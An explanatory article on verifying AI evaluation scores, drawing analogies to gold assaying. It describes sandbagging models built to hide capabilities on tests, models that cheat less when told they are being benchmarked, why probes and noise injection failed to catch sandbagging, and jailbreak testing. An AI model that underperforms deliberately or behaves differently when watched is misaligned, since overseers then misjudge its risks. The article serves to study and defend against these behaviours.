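Cruder sandbagging is easier to catch. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* reports that Llama 3 8B, a small model, chose answers largely by their position in the list when instructed to sandbag on multiple-choice questions. Shuffling the options exposed this pattern, but a more capable model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

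Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, did better than transcripts or prompts. The blue team trained its probes to distinguish honest statements from dishonest ones, and the probes gave Cedar high scores for deception on many tasks. The team didn't trust the probes enough to change its verdict, partly because they also reacted to harmless quirks in other models. The probes failed to expose Oak, even in later analysis. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and generalise poorly between types of deception.

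The most effective method was to train the model under test repeatedly on one worked demonstration per task. Each demonstration was a transcript of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, solving a problem correctly. After this training, Cedar's scores rose above those it had achieved with the password, and the team correctly changed its verdict.

The team ran out of time to do this for the hacking puzzles, so it tried training Oak on other tasks. Oak's score on the puzzles didn't improve, and the team wrongly cleared Oak, which it had flagged in the first phase. After the game, the researchers found that one demonstration of a hacking puzzle would have raised Oak's score by about 35 points. One demonstration could restore full performance in both sandbaggers, but Oak needed a demonstration of a puzzle because it sandbagged only on the puzzles. Cedar, which sandbagged broadly, also improved on tasks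 that it hadn't been shown. For example, a demonstration of a science question raised its score at noughts and crosses by 41 points, to 100%.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the reference model gained 10 points on some reasoning tasks. At noughts and crosses, the opponent always played the same way, so most models could copy the winning moves and became almost perfect.

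Part of a small gain can also be luck, because the team kept the training stage with the highest score. If there are ten stages, each with an independent standard error of 1.6 points, a model that has learned nothing will appear to gain about 2.5 points on average. Choosing the stage by its score on a separate set of items avoids this.

Taylor and colleagues list several reasons not to generalise too far. Both sandbaggers came from the same base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The study used only ten test models, including five in a practice game, and a single blue team. The tasks had clear right answers, unlike much of the work that a dangerous model might help with. The sandbagging was also artificial, because the red team had trained it in directly. A model that had to reason about when to underperform might leave more evidence, or it might resist elicitation better.

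### Purpose-built sandbaggers as reference samples

A password-locked model is a reference sample for testing detection methods. Its score with the password corresponds to the agreed value, and the evaluator has to notice that its score without the password is too low.

Easy reference samples can make a method look better than it is. In the practice game, where the red team made little effort to hide the sandbagging, the blue team caught one of the two sandbaggers and accused no honest models. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* reports that adding random noise to the weights often improves a sandbagging model's performance but worsens an honest one's, and calls this a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method on Cedar and Oak after the game. With the best amount of noise, scores averaged 1.09 times the score without noise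 where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times where it was performing well. The gap was too small and inconsistent to classify a model reliably.

Sharing models made to underperform deliberately need not be dangerous. Those released with *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) are no more capable than the public models they were made from. But evaluators can learn to recognise released models, just as laboratories recognise commercial reference samples, so a blind test needs new ones. Released models are still useful for developing methods.

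The following test adapts the auditing game for routine use. No evaluator is known to run it.

1. Someone outside the evaluation team prepares about 20 sandbagging models and 20 honest ones from several base models, and records their scores with and without the password.
2. The honest models include some that are simply weak and some with further training on harmless material, so that neither a low score nor signs of training give the answer away.
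3. The evaluator receives the models in random order, without being told how many are sandbagging.
4. The evaluator examines each one with the time and access that a real evaluation would allow, and states a probability of sandbagging for each task.
5. The person with the key scores the answers, using a threshold for accusations that everyone agreed on beforehand.

Two error rates matter:

miss rate = sandbagging models that the evaluator clears ÷ all sandbagging models

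false alarm rate = honest models that the evaluator flags ÷ all honest models

The blue team missed one of the two sandbaggers in each phase of the auditing game. It raised false alarms about all three honest models in the first phase and two of them in the second.

The stated probabilities contain more information than the verdicts. One way to score them is to average the squared difference between each probability and the truth (1 for sandbagging, 0 for honest). Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25. The probabilities in the table give the blue team scores of 0.63 in the first phase and 0.45 in the second. Training access therefore helped, but the team would still have done better by saying 50% every time.

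Suppose an evaluator misses 4 of 20 sandbagging models and flags 3 of 20 honest ones. The miss rate is 20% and the false alarm rate is 15%, but with so few models, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 44%, and the false alarm rate from about 3% to 38%. Even an evaluator who caught all 20 sandbagging models might have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

The reliability of an accusation also depends on how common sandbagging is. If the measured rates are right and 50 of 1,000 models really sandbag, the evaluator will flag 40 of those and about 143 of the 950 honest ones, so only 22% of the accusations will be correct. If the evaluator clears a model, the chance that it is sandbagging falls from 5% to about 1.2%. Nobody knows what proportion of models really sandbag, and the error rates for password-locked models may not apply to models that sandbag for other reasons.

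### Prompting, training and two kinds of assay

Gold laboratories also use methods that can miss some of the gold in a sample. A cyanide solution dissolves only the gold it can reach, so gold enclosed in other minerals stays behind. Fire assay melts the whole portion and normally collects nearly all the gold. If cyanide gives 1.6 g/t and fire assay gives 2.0 g/t on the same powder, the cyanide extracted about 80% of the gold. A mining company that used only cyanide could badly underestimate how much gold the rock contains.

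Prompting is a little like cyanide, because it brings out only the ability that a model will show without changes to its weights. Training is more like fire assay. For a password-locked model, the evaluator can calculate how much of the hidden ability each method recovers:

recovery = (score after elicitation − ordinary score) ÷ (score with password − ordinary score).

Suppose the model that scores 35% has a password that raises its score to 70%. If the best prompt brings it to 38%, prompting recovers 3 points of the 35-point gap, or about 9%. If training brings it to 66%, training recovers 31 points, or about 89%.

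Unlike fire assay, which can't add gold to a sample, training can add ability to a model. Oak's score on the hacking puzzles rose by about 35 points after training but by only 13 with the password, a recovery of about 270%. An evaluator without the password might have concluded that Oak was hiding almost three times as much ability as it really was. The extra gain could come from a new skill, or from an old one that ordinary prompts hadn't brought out.

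Training an honest reference model on the same demonstration gives some idea of how much of the gain is normal. If the reference gains 10 points and the model under test gains 31, about 21 points remain unexplained. But honest models differ in how much they gain from the same training, so this correction is rough.

A second difference is that the gold in a sample stays the same whichever method the laboratory chooses, whereas a sandbagging model might perform well on the tasks used for training and continue to underperform elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues consider this a weakness of training as a safeguard, and their password-locked models, which simply respond to a string, can't show how serious it is.

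### Whether the model recognises the test

Unlike a password-locked model, a model that sandbags by its own strategy has to recognise a test, or at least suspect one. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. The simplest way to measure it is to search a model's reasoning for remarks about being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate of such remarks in frontier models, but treats it as a lower bound on how often they notice a test.

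*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compares what models write with what probes detect inside them. Six open-weight models each answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times. For every model, a language-model judge found no sign that the model knew it was being tested in at least 93.9% of the answers. Yet probes could distinguish test questions from real users' messages, with an AUC above 0.7 in the best layer of every model (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probes may have partly detected style, since benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in style as well as purpose. The probe's score for a question barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested.

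*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that asking a model afterwards if it recognised a test doesn't show whether it had recognised it when answering the original question. The researchers trained a model to leave a marker whenever it recognises a test, usually without saying that it has. Such a model could serve as a reference sample for checking methods meant to detect unstated awareness of being tested.

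A model's awareness that it is being tested matters to an evaluator only if it changes the model's behaviour, and findings on this are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one study in which stated awareness had a limited effect on behaviour and another in which models reacted more to safety tests than to capability tests. A test of dangerous capabilities could look to a model like either kind of test.

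Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models tried to look safe when tested. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Describing what the test measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions shifted results in opposite directions.

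*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on newer models and calls it very tentative. Given a task on which it could cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 34% of runs normally, and in 7% when the prompt began with a statement that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The rate for the older Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The added statement also hints at what the test measures, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Hsu and Arnesen's.

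Researchers can also suppress a model's internal signs of awareness that it is being tested. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report in which doing so moderately increased misaligned behaviour, so the unmodified model had looked somewhat better than it should. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model remarked so often on being tested. AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

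An evaluator can test whether awareness affects a capability score by running the same items twice, once with a notice that this is a dangerous-capability test and once without. *Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design with a version of the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 that the researchers had trained further. The notice describes a fictional test of whether models could falsify research results, and warns that models that score too high will lose some of their abilities. Without the notice, the model sees only the task.

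On the 200-item test described earlier, where honest runs rarely differ by more than 4.4 points, a drop from 60% to 52% when the notice appears would be suspicious. The evaluator would still have to check whether the model openly refused some items, since refusals also lower the score but aren't concealed. If the scores are equal, the model may be honest, or it may have recognised that the version without the notice was also a test.

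Making tests more realistic should reduce this last problem. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* replays real conversations, with identifying details removed, using the model a developer is about to release. This method is better for testing everyday behaviour than dangerous capabilities, since few ordinary conversations would require a model to use those capabilities fully.

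### Removing sandbagging without proving it

Training restored performance more reliably than any method detected sandbagging, so Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on the evaluation tasks whether or not they suspect sandbagging. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't have to explain why its score was low. Training also brings out abilities that were hidden by a poor prompt rather than by sandbagging.

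The case for this approach is strongest for open-weight models. Suppose safeguards are required at a score of 60%, and a model scores 48% normally and 65% after training. Anyone can download the weights and repeat the training, so the 65% matters even if the model was honest. If the developer keeps the weights and doesn't let users train the model, the cause of the gap matters more, because a sandbagging model might reach 65% as soon as the test is over, while an honest model might never reach it in use.

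AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still important, because a model that sandbags might also deceive people in other ways, and training the sandbagging away on one set of tasks wouldn't necessarily stop that. A regulator would also want to know if the developer had deliberately made the model sandbag. And without a way to detect sandbagging, an evaluator who sees no improvement after training can't tell whether the model was already performing at its full ability or the training failed.

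Training also requires good demonstrations, which may not exist for open-ended work such as research. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* adds that future models may reason in ways that are hard to imitate, so neither people nor other models could write suitable examples. In its experiments, a weaker trusted model produces training data on other subjects for a model that sandbags only on mathematics. This is the kind of transfer that failed with Oak.

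Outside evaluators often lack the access they would need to train a model, so the developer may have to do it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained its open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking before releasing it, though the purpose was to estimate the worst that a malicious user could achieve. The trained model still fell short of OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, but a non-disclosure agreement required OpenAI to approve what METR published. A developer whose release depends on a low score has little reason to train as hard as it can. Ideally, an outside evaluator would also run the training, or at least test the developer's method on a password-locked model whose full score the developer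 doesn't know.

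## Having a second evaluator repeat the work

Buyers and sellers of metal both have a financial stake in what a shipment contains, so many of their contracts provide for an assay exchange. Each side assays its own sample, and they exchange results simultaneously so that neither can adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the results differ by no more than an agreed amount, called the splitting limit, the parties take the average. Otherwise, an umpire laboratory assays a sample that has stayed sealed until then. The contract sets in advance how the umpire's result affects the price and who pays for the umpire's assay.

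### An umpire rule with numbers

Umicore's *Guidelines for Resolving Refining Settlement Discrepancies* (2024) describe how the precious-metals refiner resolves differences between its assay results and those of its customers in the United States and Canada. The refiner takes separate samples for itself, the customer and an umpire. If the refiner's and customer's results differ by 0.3 percentage points or less, the settlement is their average. Otherwise the parties can negotiate, or the customer can ask for an umpire assay. If an umpire is used, the settlement is the middle of the three results, and the party whose result is farther from the umpire's pays for the umpire assay.

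Suppose a customer sends in 100 kg of gold alloy:

| Customer | Refiner | Umpire | Settlement | Who pays the umpire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 58.6% | 58.4% | Not needed | 58.5% (average) | Nobody |
| 58.9% | 58.3% | 58.5% | 58.5% (umpire) | Customer |
| 58.9% | 58.3% | 58.1% | 58.3% (middle) | Customer |
| 58.9% | 58.3% | 58.6% | 58.6% (umpire) | Both, equally |

The rule limits what a party can gain by exaggerating but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose both sides measure 58.5%, and the customer reports 58.8%. The gap is just within the limit, so they settle at the average, 58.65%, and the customer is paid $15,000 for 150 g of gold that isn't there, at $100 a gram. If the refiner's result had been slightly lower, the lot would have gone to the umpire, and the customer would probably have lost only the umpire's fee. Esbensen and Vogel, in *The Elephant in the Room*, put that fee at $1,000 to $2,000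 per element and consider it barely a deterrent.

A narrower limit would reduce the reward for exaggerating but send more honest disagreements to the umpire. Ideally the limit would be based on how much two careful laboratories normally differ, but according to Murray, of Asahi Refining in Canada, the parties usually negotiate it, often with very little regard for what the laboratories can achieve. Datamine's *Assay Rules*, a guide to contract software, describes a variant of these terms for coal in which the seller's result stands whenever the two results differ by more than the limit. That would give a buyer no protection against a badly inflated certificate.

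Esbensen and Vogel's main objection is that all three samples usually come from one larger sample of the shipment. If that sample is richer than the rest of the shipment, all three laboratories can agree on a figure that is too high. An umpire settles which laboratory measured the sample correctly, but even a correct measurement may differ from what the shipment contains.

### Three depths of re-run

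A second AI evaluator can also start from material closer to or farther from the published score.

| What the second evaluator does | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the stored transcripts again | Altered marks, a faulty grader, arithmetic errors, visible cheating | Invented transcripts, unreported runs, the wrong model |
| Repeats the test through the developer's interface | Also invented transcripts and a lucky or hand-picked run | A special model behind the interface, contamination |
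| Tests independently obtained weights on fresh items | Also contamination, and a tested model that differs from the released one | Sandbagging, unless the evaluator also trains the model |

"Independently obtained" means that the evaluator downloads the weights from the same public source as everyone else, because weights sent by the developer could be a different version. If a model is available only through an interface, the evaluator has to rely on methods that only partly verify which model is answering. New test items can still expose contamination in such a model, but only the first time they are used.

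Doing all three in order helps locate a problem. Suppose a developer reports 72% on a 200-item test. Re-grading gives 71%, so the marks look sound. A repeat through the interface gives 70%, which is within the 4.4 points that two honest runs might differ by in the earlier example. The downloaded weights then score 58% on 200 fresh items. The 14-point gap has a standard error of about 4.7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The fresh items may be harder, which testing a reference model on both sets could show. If they aren't, either the model had seen the old items or the interface serves a better model than the public download. Running the downloaded weights on the old items would distinguish the two.

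### The joint testing exercises

Government institutes have tested models together three times, in exercises published between November 2024 and July 2025 by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science). The exercises were meant to improve testing methods, not to check developers' published scores.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Main disagreement |
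|---|---|---|
| November 2024, general benchmarks | The American, British and Singaporean institutes | Up to 6.5 points on one benchmark and 9.4 on another |
| February 2025, ten languages | Singapore, with re-runs by Japan and Australia; Britain for hacking tasks | Automated and human graders differed on up to 18.9% of answers in one language |
| July 2025, agents | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia for hacking tasks | Two automated graders differed from humans on about 23% and 28% of transcripts |

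The pilot in November 2024 came closest to having several laboratories test the same sample. The Singaporean, British and American institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with eight worked examples and instructions to reason step by step. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, Singapore first measured 89.9%, while the final British and American scores were 94.8% and 96.4%. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted final answers and in the limits they had set on the length of the reasoning. Singapore's score rose to 96.2% after the correction.

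The comparison was worth making, because none of the institutes could have known from its own score that something was wrong. But the correction was not blind. If evaluators look for mistakes only in the result that stands out, their scores will converge even when the majority is wrong. Strathcona avoided this at Busang by having the laboratories hold back their results until all three had finished.

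On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately used different prompts. Singapore scored 77.5 and Britain 73.3 with basic instructions. The American institute had the model reason step by step, spent longer improving its prompt, and scored 82.7. A gap of more than nine points can therefore arise without error or dishonesty. If a second evaluator gets a lower score than the developer, it has to rule out weaker elicitation before suspecting anything else.

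For the February 2025 exercise, members translated over 6,000 prompts to test whether the safeguards of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, held up in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings in slightly different computing environments. Human graders then checked an automated grader's results and disagreed with 18.9% of them in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, often because an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. For the hacking tasks, the members agreed on all prompts before they started, which saved time compared with the November exercise, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global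 Languages* (2025).

### When the graders disagree about an agent

The July 2025 exercise moved on to testing agents. Its larger part, described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested in nine languages whether two models would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Members had to standardise much more than prompts, because each task came with simulated tools. If a translator changed a name in a task but not in the matching tool, the tool could fail, and the agent would look incapable instead of safe or unsafe.

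In the exercise described in UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, Singapore ran the agents, and people from the participating countries graded the transcripts in their own languages. The organisers kept the automated graders' verdicts on a separate sheet to avoid influencing the human graders. On average, one automated grader disagreed with the human graders about 23% of the time, and the other about 28%. Depending on the language, the rate ranged from 15% to 36% for the first and from 23% to 41% for the second. In one task, an agent was asked to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the automated graders classed the request as harmless.

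The effect on a score depends on the balance between wrong passes and wrong fails. Each model had 156 tasks per language, so a disagreement rate of 23% is about 36 transcripts. If a grader wrongly passed 18 of these and wrongly failed 18, the pass rate would stay the same, but with 30 wrong passes and 6 wrong fails it would be about 15 points too high. The automated graders were more lenient than people in most languages, so their errors probably did not cancel out. The human verdicts were also imperfect, since annotators sometimes judged the same transcript differently.

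For the hacking tasks, Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia first ran two open-weight models in a common set-up to make sure their systems matched. They fixed the temperature at 0.7, gave the agents the same tools, and allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each then varied different settings, so most of the work was divided among them rather than repeated. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. A more serious problem was faults in the testing environment, which the models ran into on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The tasks were still solvable, but the faults may have lowered the scores. If so, every evaluator using the same environment would get scores that were too low.

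The published accounts of this exercise also contradict each other. Seah and colleagues write that higher temperatures reduced the performance of "Model E" and left "Model F" unaffected, whereas UK AISI's summary reverses the two models. Someone probably swapped the labels, the same kind of mistake that Bloom's reference sample revealed in a batch of drill core.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

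In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface and compared the results with those of four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because each company knew its own models better and had different access to them. One test was also uneven because it used conversations that people had found by searching for ways to make particular OpenAI models disobey their instructions. Claude did well when OpenAI replayed these conversations to it, but it might have had other weaknesses that nobody had searched for. OpenAI left out some tests because the two companies structure their instructions to models differently.

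On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), the Claude models scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI's staff read many of the failures and concluded that grading errors explained most of the gap. The automated grader often failed answers that redirected a request to something harmless instead of refusing it outright. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. A developer that tests a competitor's model should therefore check its own grader on planted answers in the competitor's style before trusting it.

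PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw some worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. The exchange was useful as a second opinion, but it was not a re-run, because neither company tried to reproduce a score that the other had published.

### Outside scores that contradicted a developer's

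The clearest case from 2026 is GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on software engineering tasks that CAISI had created, the model scored significantly lower than the older Opus 4.6. CAISI did agree that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for coding when it came out.

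Contamination of the public benchmarks could explain this result, as could training aimed at the kinds of task they contain. GLM-5.2 may also be weaker at the work CAISI chose. Outsiders can't easily tell which of these explanations is right, because the new test would lose much of its value if CAISI published it. Harder items can't explain the result on their own, because Opus 4.6 faced the same ones.

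CAISI ran the weights of another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, on rented processors with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It began by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and other second evaluators could do the same. Matching the score made it less likely that a faulty set-up would explain any later differences, although a set-up that works for science questions can still fail for agents. CAISI judged V4 to be about eight months behind the American frontier. According to Digital Today, CAISI put the model, released in April 2026, at about the level of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025.

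Both evaluations were possible because the weights were public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluation reports since 2023. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with the developer, and the three without company involvement all covered DeepSeek or Qwen models, which are Chinese. So the models that are easiest to test independently are not the ones with the greatest known capabilities. CAISI is part of the American government, which has an interest in how Chinese models compare with American ones. This doesn't make its results wrong, but it would be useful for an institute in another country to repeat them.

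### Testing the evaluators themselves

An umpire checks one disputed result, whereas a proficiency test checks a laboratory. An organiser sends portions of the same powder to many laboratories, agrees on a value, and gives each laboratory a score:

z = (laboratory's result − agreed value) ÷ allowed standard deviation.

If the agreed value is 2.00 g/t and the allowed standard deviation is 0.08, a laboratory that reports 2.20 gets a z-score of 2.5. Organisers usually accept scores between −2 and 2, treat scores beyond that as a warning, and fail a laboratory at 3 or more in either direction.

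Accreditation is broader than proficiency testing. Bodies such as NATA assess laboratories against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, and comparing results with other laboratories is only one of its expectations. Both schemes are better at finding incompetence than dishonesty. Accreditation did not stop ALS staff from altering certificates, and a proficiency test probably wouldn't have either, because nobody had a reason to alter its result.

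No known AI scheme scores evaluators in this way. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation grades models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*), whereas a proficiency test would grade the organisations that test them. The November 2024 pilot came closer to a proficiency test. If the agreed GSM8K score had been 95.6%, the average of the British and American results, and the allowed standard deviation one percentage point, Singapore's first result would have had a z-score of −5.7 and its corrected result 0.6. However, three institutes are too few to establish a reliable agreed value, and nobody set a pass mark.

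The network's best-practice guidance could be the start of a standard for evaluators, although the network finished it only in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). An accreditation body could turn parts of it into requirements, such as keeping full logs. The body could then send every applicant the same open-weight model to evaluate, ideally disguised as an ordinary client's.

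### Who chooses and pays the umpire

Umicore names three acceptable laboratories in advance, and the parties have to agree on one. Other contracts rotate the umpire. In the software that Datamine describes, the next laboratory on the list gets the next disputed lot. Neither side can then look for a favourable umpire after a dispute has started. The choice still needs some care, because the same company may work for both sides of the market. SGS (2013), for example, advertises laboratories that do both umpire assays and assays for individual parties.

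AI developers have much more influence over who checks them. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to their models. An evaluator in this position could still lose access to the next model if it published something unwelcome.

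The metal traders' rule that the losing party pays would be hard to apply to AI evaluations. A buyer and a seller of metal have opposite interests and each brings its own assay, whereas in AI the developer's score is often the only one. A small non-profit evaluator might also avoid disputing a score if it risked having to pay for a third evaluation. It might be fairer for every developer to pay a fixed fee into a common fund and for someone independent to assign an evaluator from an approved list. The developer would have to give every assigned evaluator the same access, whatever that evaluator had published before.

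### Shared tools and shared errors

Standard software makes results easier to compare, but it can hide errors. The institutes noticed that Singapore's GSM8K score was too low only because their software differed. If all three had used Singapore's original code, they might all have measured about 90% and taken their agreement as confirmation. A shared grader or set of faulty items can hide errors in the same way, as with the metal traders whose three samples all come from one unrepresentative sample.

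The second evaluator can run the test twice. The first run uses the developer's code and settings to check whether the score is reproducible. For the second run, the evaluator writes its own code for extracting answers and uses a different grader, ideally from another model family. If only the second run's score differs from the developer's, the cause is the extraction code or the grader, and people can read the affected transcripts to find out which version was right.

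### What a re-run costs

An umpire assay is cheap compared with repeating an agent evaluation. The July 2025 exercise had 119 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, so running one model in one set-up could use up to about 3 billion tokens. Human review adds to the cost. The fraud and leakage tests covered two models and nine languages and produced about 2,800 transcripts. At ten minutes each, one person would need about 470 hours to read them all.

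According to UK AISI's summary, France's evaluation institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which results would change a decision, then start with light testing and test more thoroughly where that reveals something. For re-runs, this could mean re-grading a sample of transcripts from every evaluation, repeating some tests through the interface, and reserving fresh items for the scores that matter most. Mining companies do something similar when they send many pulverised samples to a second laboratory but drill only a few twin holes.

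A small sample of re-runs mainly catches widespread problems. If 5 of 100 submissions contain a falsified score, an evaluator who re-runs two at random has about a 10% chance of picking at least one of the five, compared with 68% for an evaluator who re-runs 20. The evaluator should choose the sample after the developers submit their scores, so that nobody knows in advance which ones will go unchecked.

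### Repeating a test whose items are secret

A second evaluator normally needs the test items, but items from a test for biological weapons or hacking may contain information that helps an attacker. Publishing them would also contaminate the training data of later models. According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute proposes "selective disclosure", in which evaluators are open about a test's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. This lets readers judge the test's design but not repeat the test.

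Evaluators could work around this in three ways. The original evaluator could share the items with one vetted umpire, who would publish only a score. The umpire could instead write new items to the same specification, which would also test for contamination, though two sets of dangerous items may differ in difficulty. Or the umpire could run the original items on the developer's model in a secure enclave, like the one used for the Gemini test, without either side revealing its secrets.

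Governments can also keep testing details secret. In autumn 2026, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents about its voluntary testing framework. The administration had reached an agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project in September, following a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act. Some details of such tests may need protection, but without a published method, an outside evaluator who got a different result could not find out why.

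## Deciding whether a result stands and what to publish

Suppose an evaluator has 400 hacking tasks, and a developer has agreed to add safeguards to any model that can solve at least 60% of such tasks. A new model solves 208 of the 400, or 52%. The evaluator must decide whether the checks support that figure, what to repeat if one of them fails, and how much to publish. It is best to set the rules for these decisions before the first run, because people who have seen the score will know which decisions favor the result they want.

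### How many control items 400 tasks need

If an evaluation of 400 tasks followed the rates that Simón Méndez recommends for drill core, the model would attempt 24 tasks a second time (duplicates), reference models would make 24 attempts (reference runs), the evaluator would mix 16 unsolvable tasks in with the real ones (blanks), and a second evaluator would repeat 16 tasks (umpire checks).

These numbers are too small. According to the detection formula for blanks, 16 blanks have about an 81% chance of revealing cheating that affects 10% of items, but only a 15% chance if it affects 1%. The chance depends on the number of blanks, not on the percentage of the test they make up. At Rowan, 4% of the samples would have been 966 blanks, almost certainly enough to reveal a fault affecting 1% of samples. Drilling programmes usually have so many samples that even a small percentage is a large number,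 but AI evaluations often have too few items for that.

The other checks have the same problem. If two runs of the model normally disagree on 10% of tasks, as in the earlier 200-item example, 24 duplicates should show two or three disagreements. But about one time in six they would show none or at least five, so they measure the noise very poorly. If the 24 reference runs are split among three reference models, each model attempts eight tasks. For a model that usually scores 60%, limits of three standard deviations would be about 24 points either side of that score, wide enough to miss a grader that wrongly fails a third of the correct answers.

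It therefore makes more sense to choose each number by what the check has to detect. The larger plan below is one possibility.

| Check | At mining rates | Larger plan | What the larger number achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 24 | 400 | Measures the standard deviation between runs to within about 15% |
| Reference runs | 24 | 300 (three models, 100 tasks each) | Usually detects a fault that costs the middle model 9 points |
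| Blanks | 16 | 59 | 95% chance of revealing cheating that touches 5% of items |
| Umpire checks | 16 | 100 | Detects a gap of more than about 6 points between two evaluators |
| Total | 80 | 859 | |

The evaluation could then run as follows:

1. Someone outside the evaluation team writes down the threshold, the number of control items, the limits for each check and the response to each kind of failure, and sends a hash of this plan to an outside log.
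2. The same person mixes the blanks in with the real tasks and disguises the reference models.
3. The evaluator runs everything through the same interface, and the software hashes each transcript as soon as it is complete.
4. The grader marks the transcripts, along with planted answers that experts have already judged.
5. The person with the key checks the control items and orders any repeats before anyone sees the new model's score.
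6. The evaluator compares the score with the threshold and publishes it with the results of the checks.

Step 5 matters because an evaluator who already knows the score is likely to look harder for faults when the score is unwelcome.

### Comparing the score with the threshold

A score below 60% doesn't establish that the model would solve fewer than 60% of similar tasks, since it might have scored higher on another 400. In *R-BED*, a proposed framework for such decisions, Srivastava (2026) accepts a claim about a rate only if the upper end of the margin of error is at or below a threshold fixed before the test. Otherwise the claim is unresolved, which Srivastava stresses does not mean safe. Nobody has tested whether the framework improves decisions, but this rule is standard statistics.

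With a single run of n tasks and a score p, the upper end of a one-sided 95% margin is about

p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For 208 of 400, the upper end is 52% + 4.1 points = 56.1%, so the model is below the threshold if the checks pass. The highest score that would count as below the threshold is 223. A model that solved 232 (58%) would have an upper end of 62.1%, so its result would be unresolved.

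Repeating the same tasks would hardly narrow the range for the model that scored 58%, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The evaluator would need about 1,650 tasks, with the score still at 58%, to bring the upper end of the range down to 60%. If that is too expensive, the developer could add the safeguards anyway.

### Repeating a failed control item with its neighbours

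A failed control item doesn't always mean that the batch is bad. If a plan has six checks and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, about 6% of faultless evaluations will fail at least one. This is why Simón Méndez advises repeating the item and its neighbours first, and the entire batch only if the error is systematic. Under SGS's rule for its own laboratories, they repeat between 25% and 100% of the batch, depending on the share of control items that failed.

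Neighbouring rock samples pass through the same crusher and furnace at about the same time. In an AI evaluation, the neighbours of a failed item are the items that shared a possible cause of the failure, such as the same software environment, the same version of the grader, or the same servers at the same time. Tasks next to each other on the list may have nothing in common, so their order is not a reliable way to identify neighbours.

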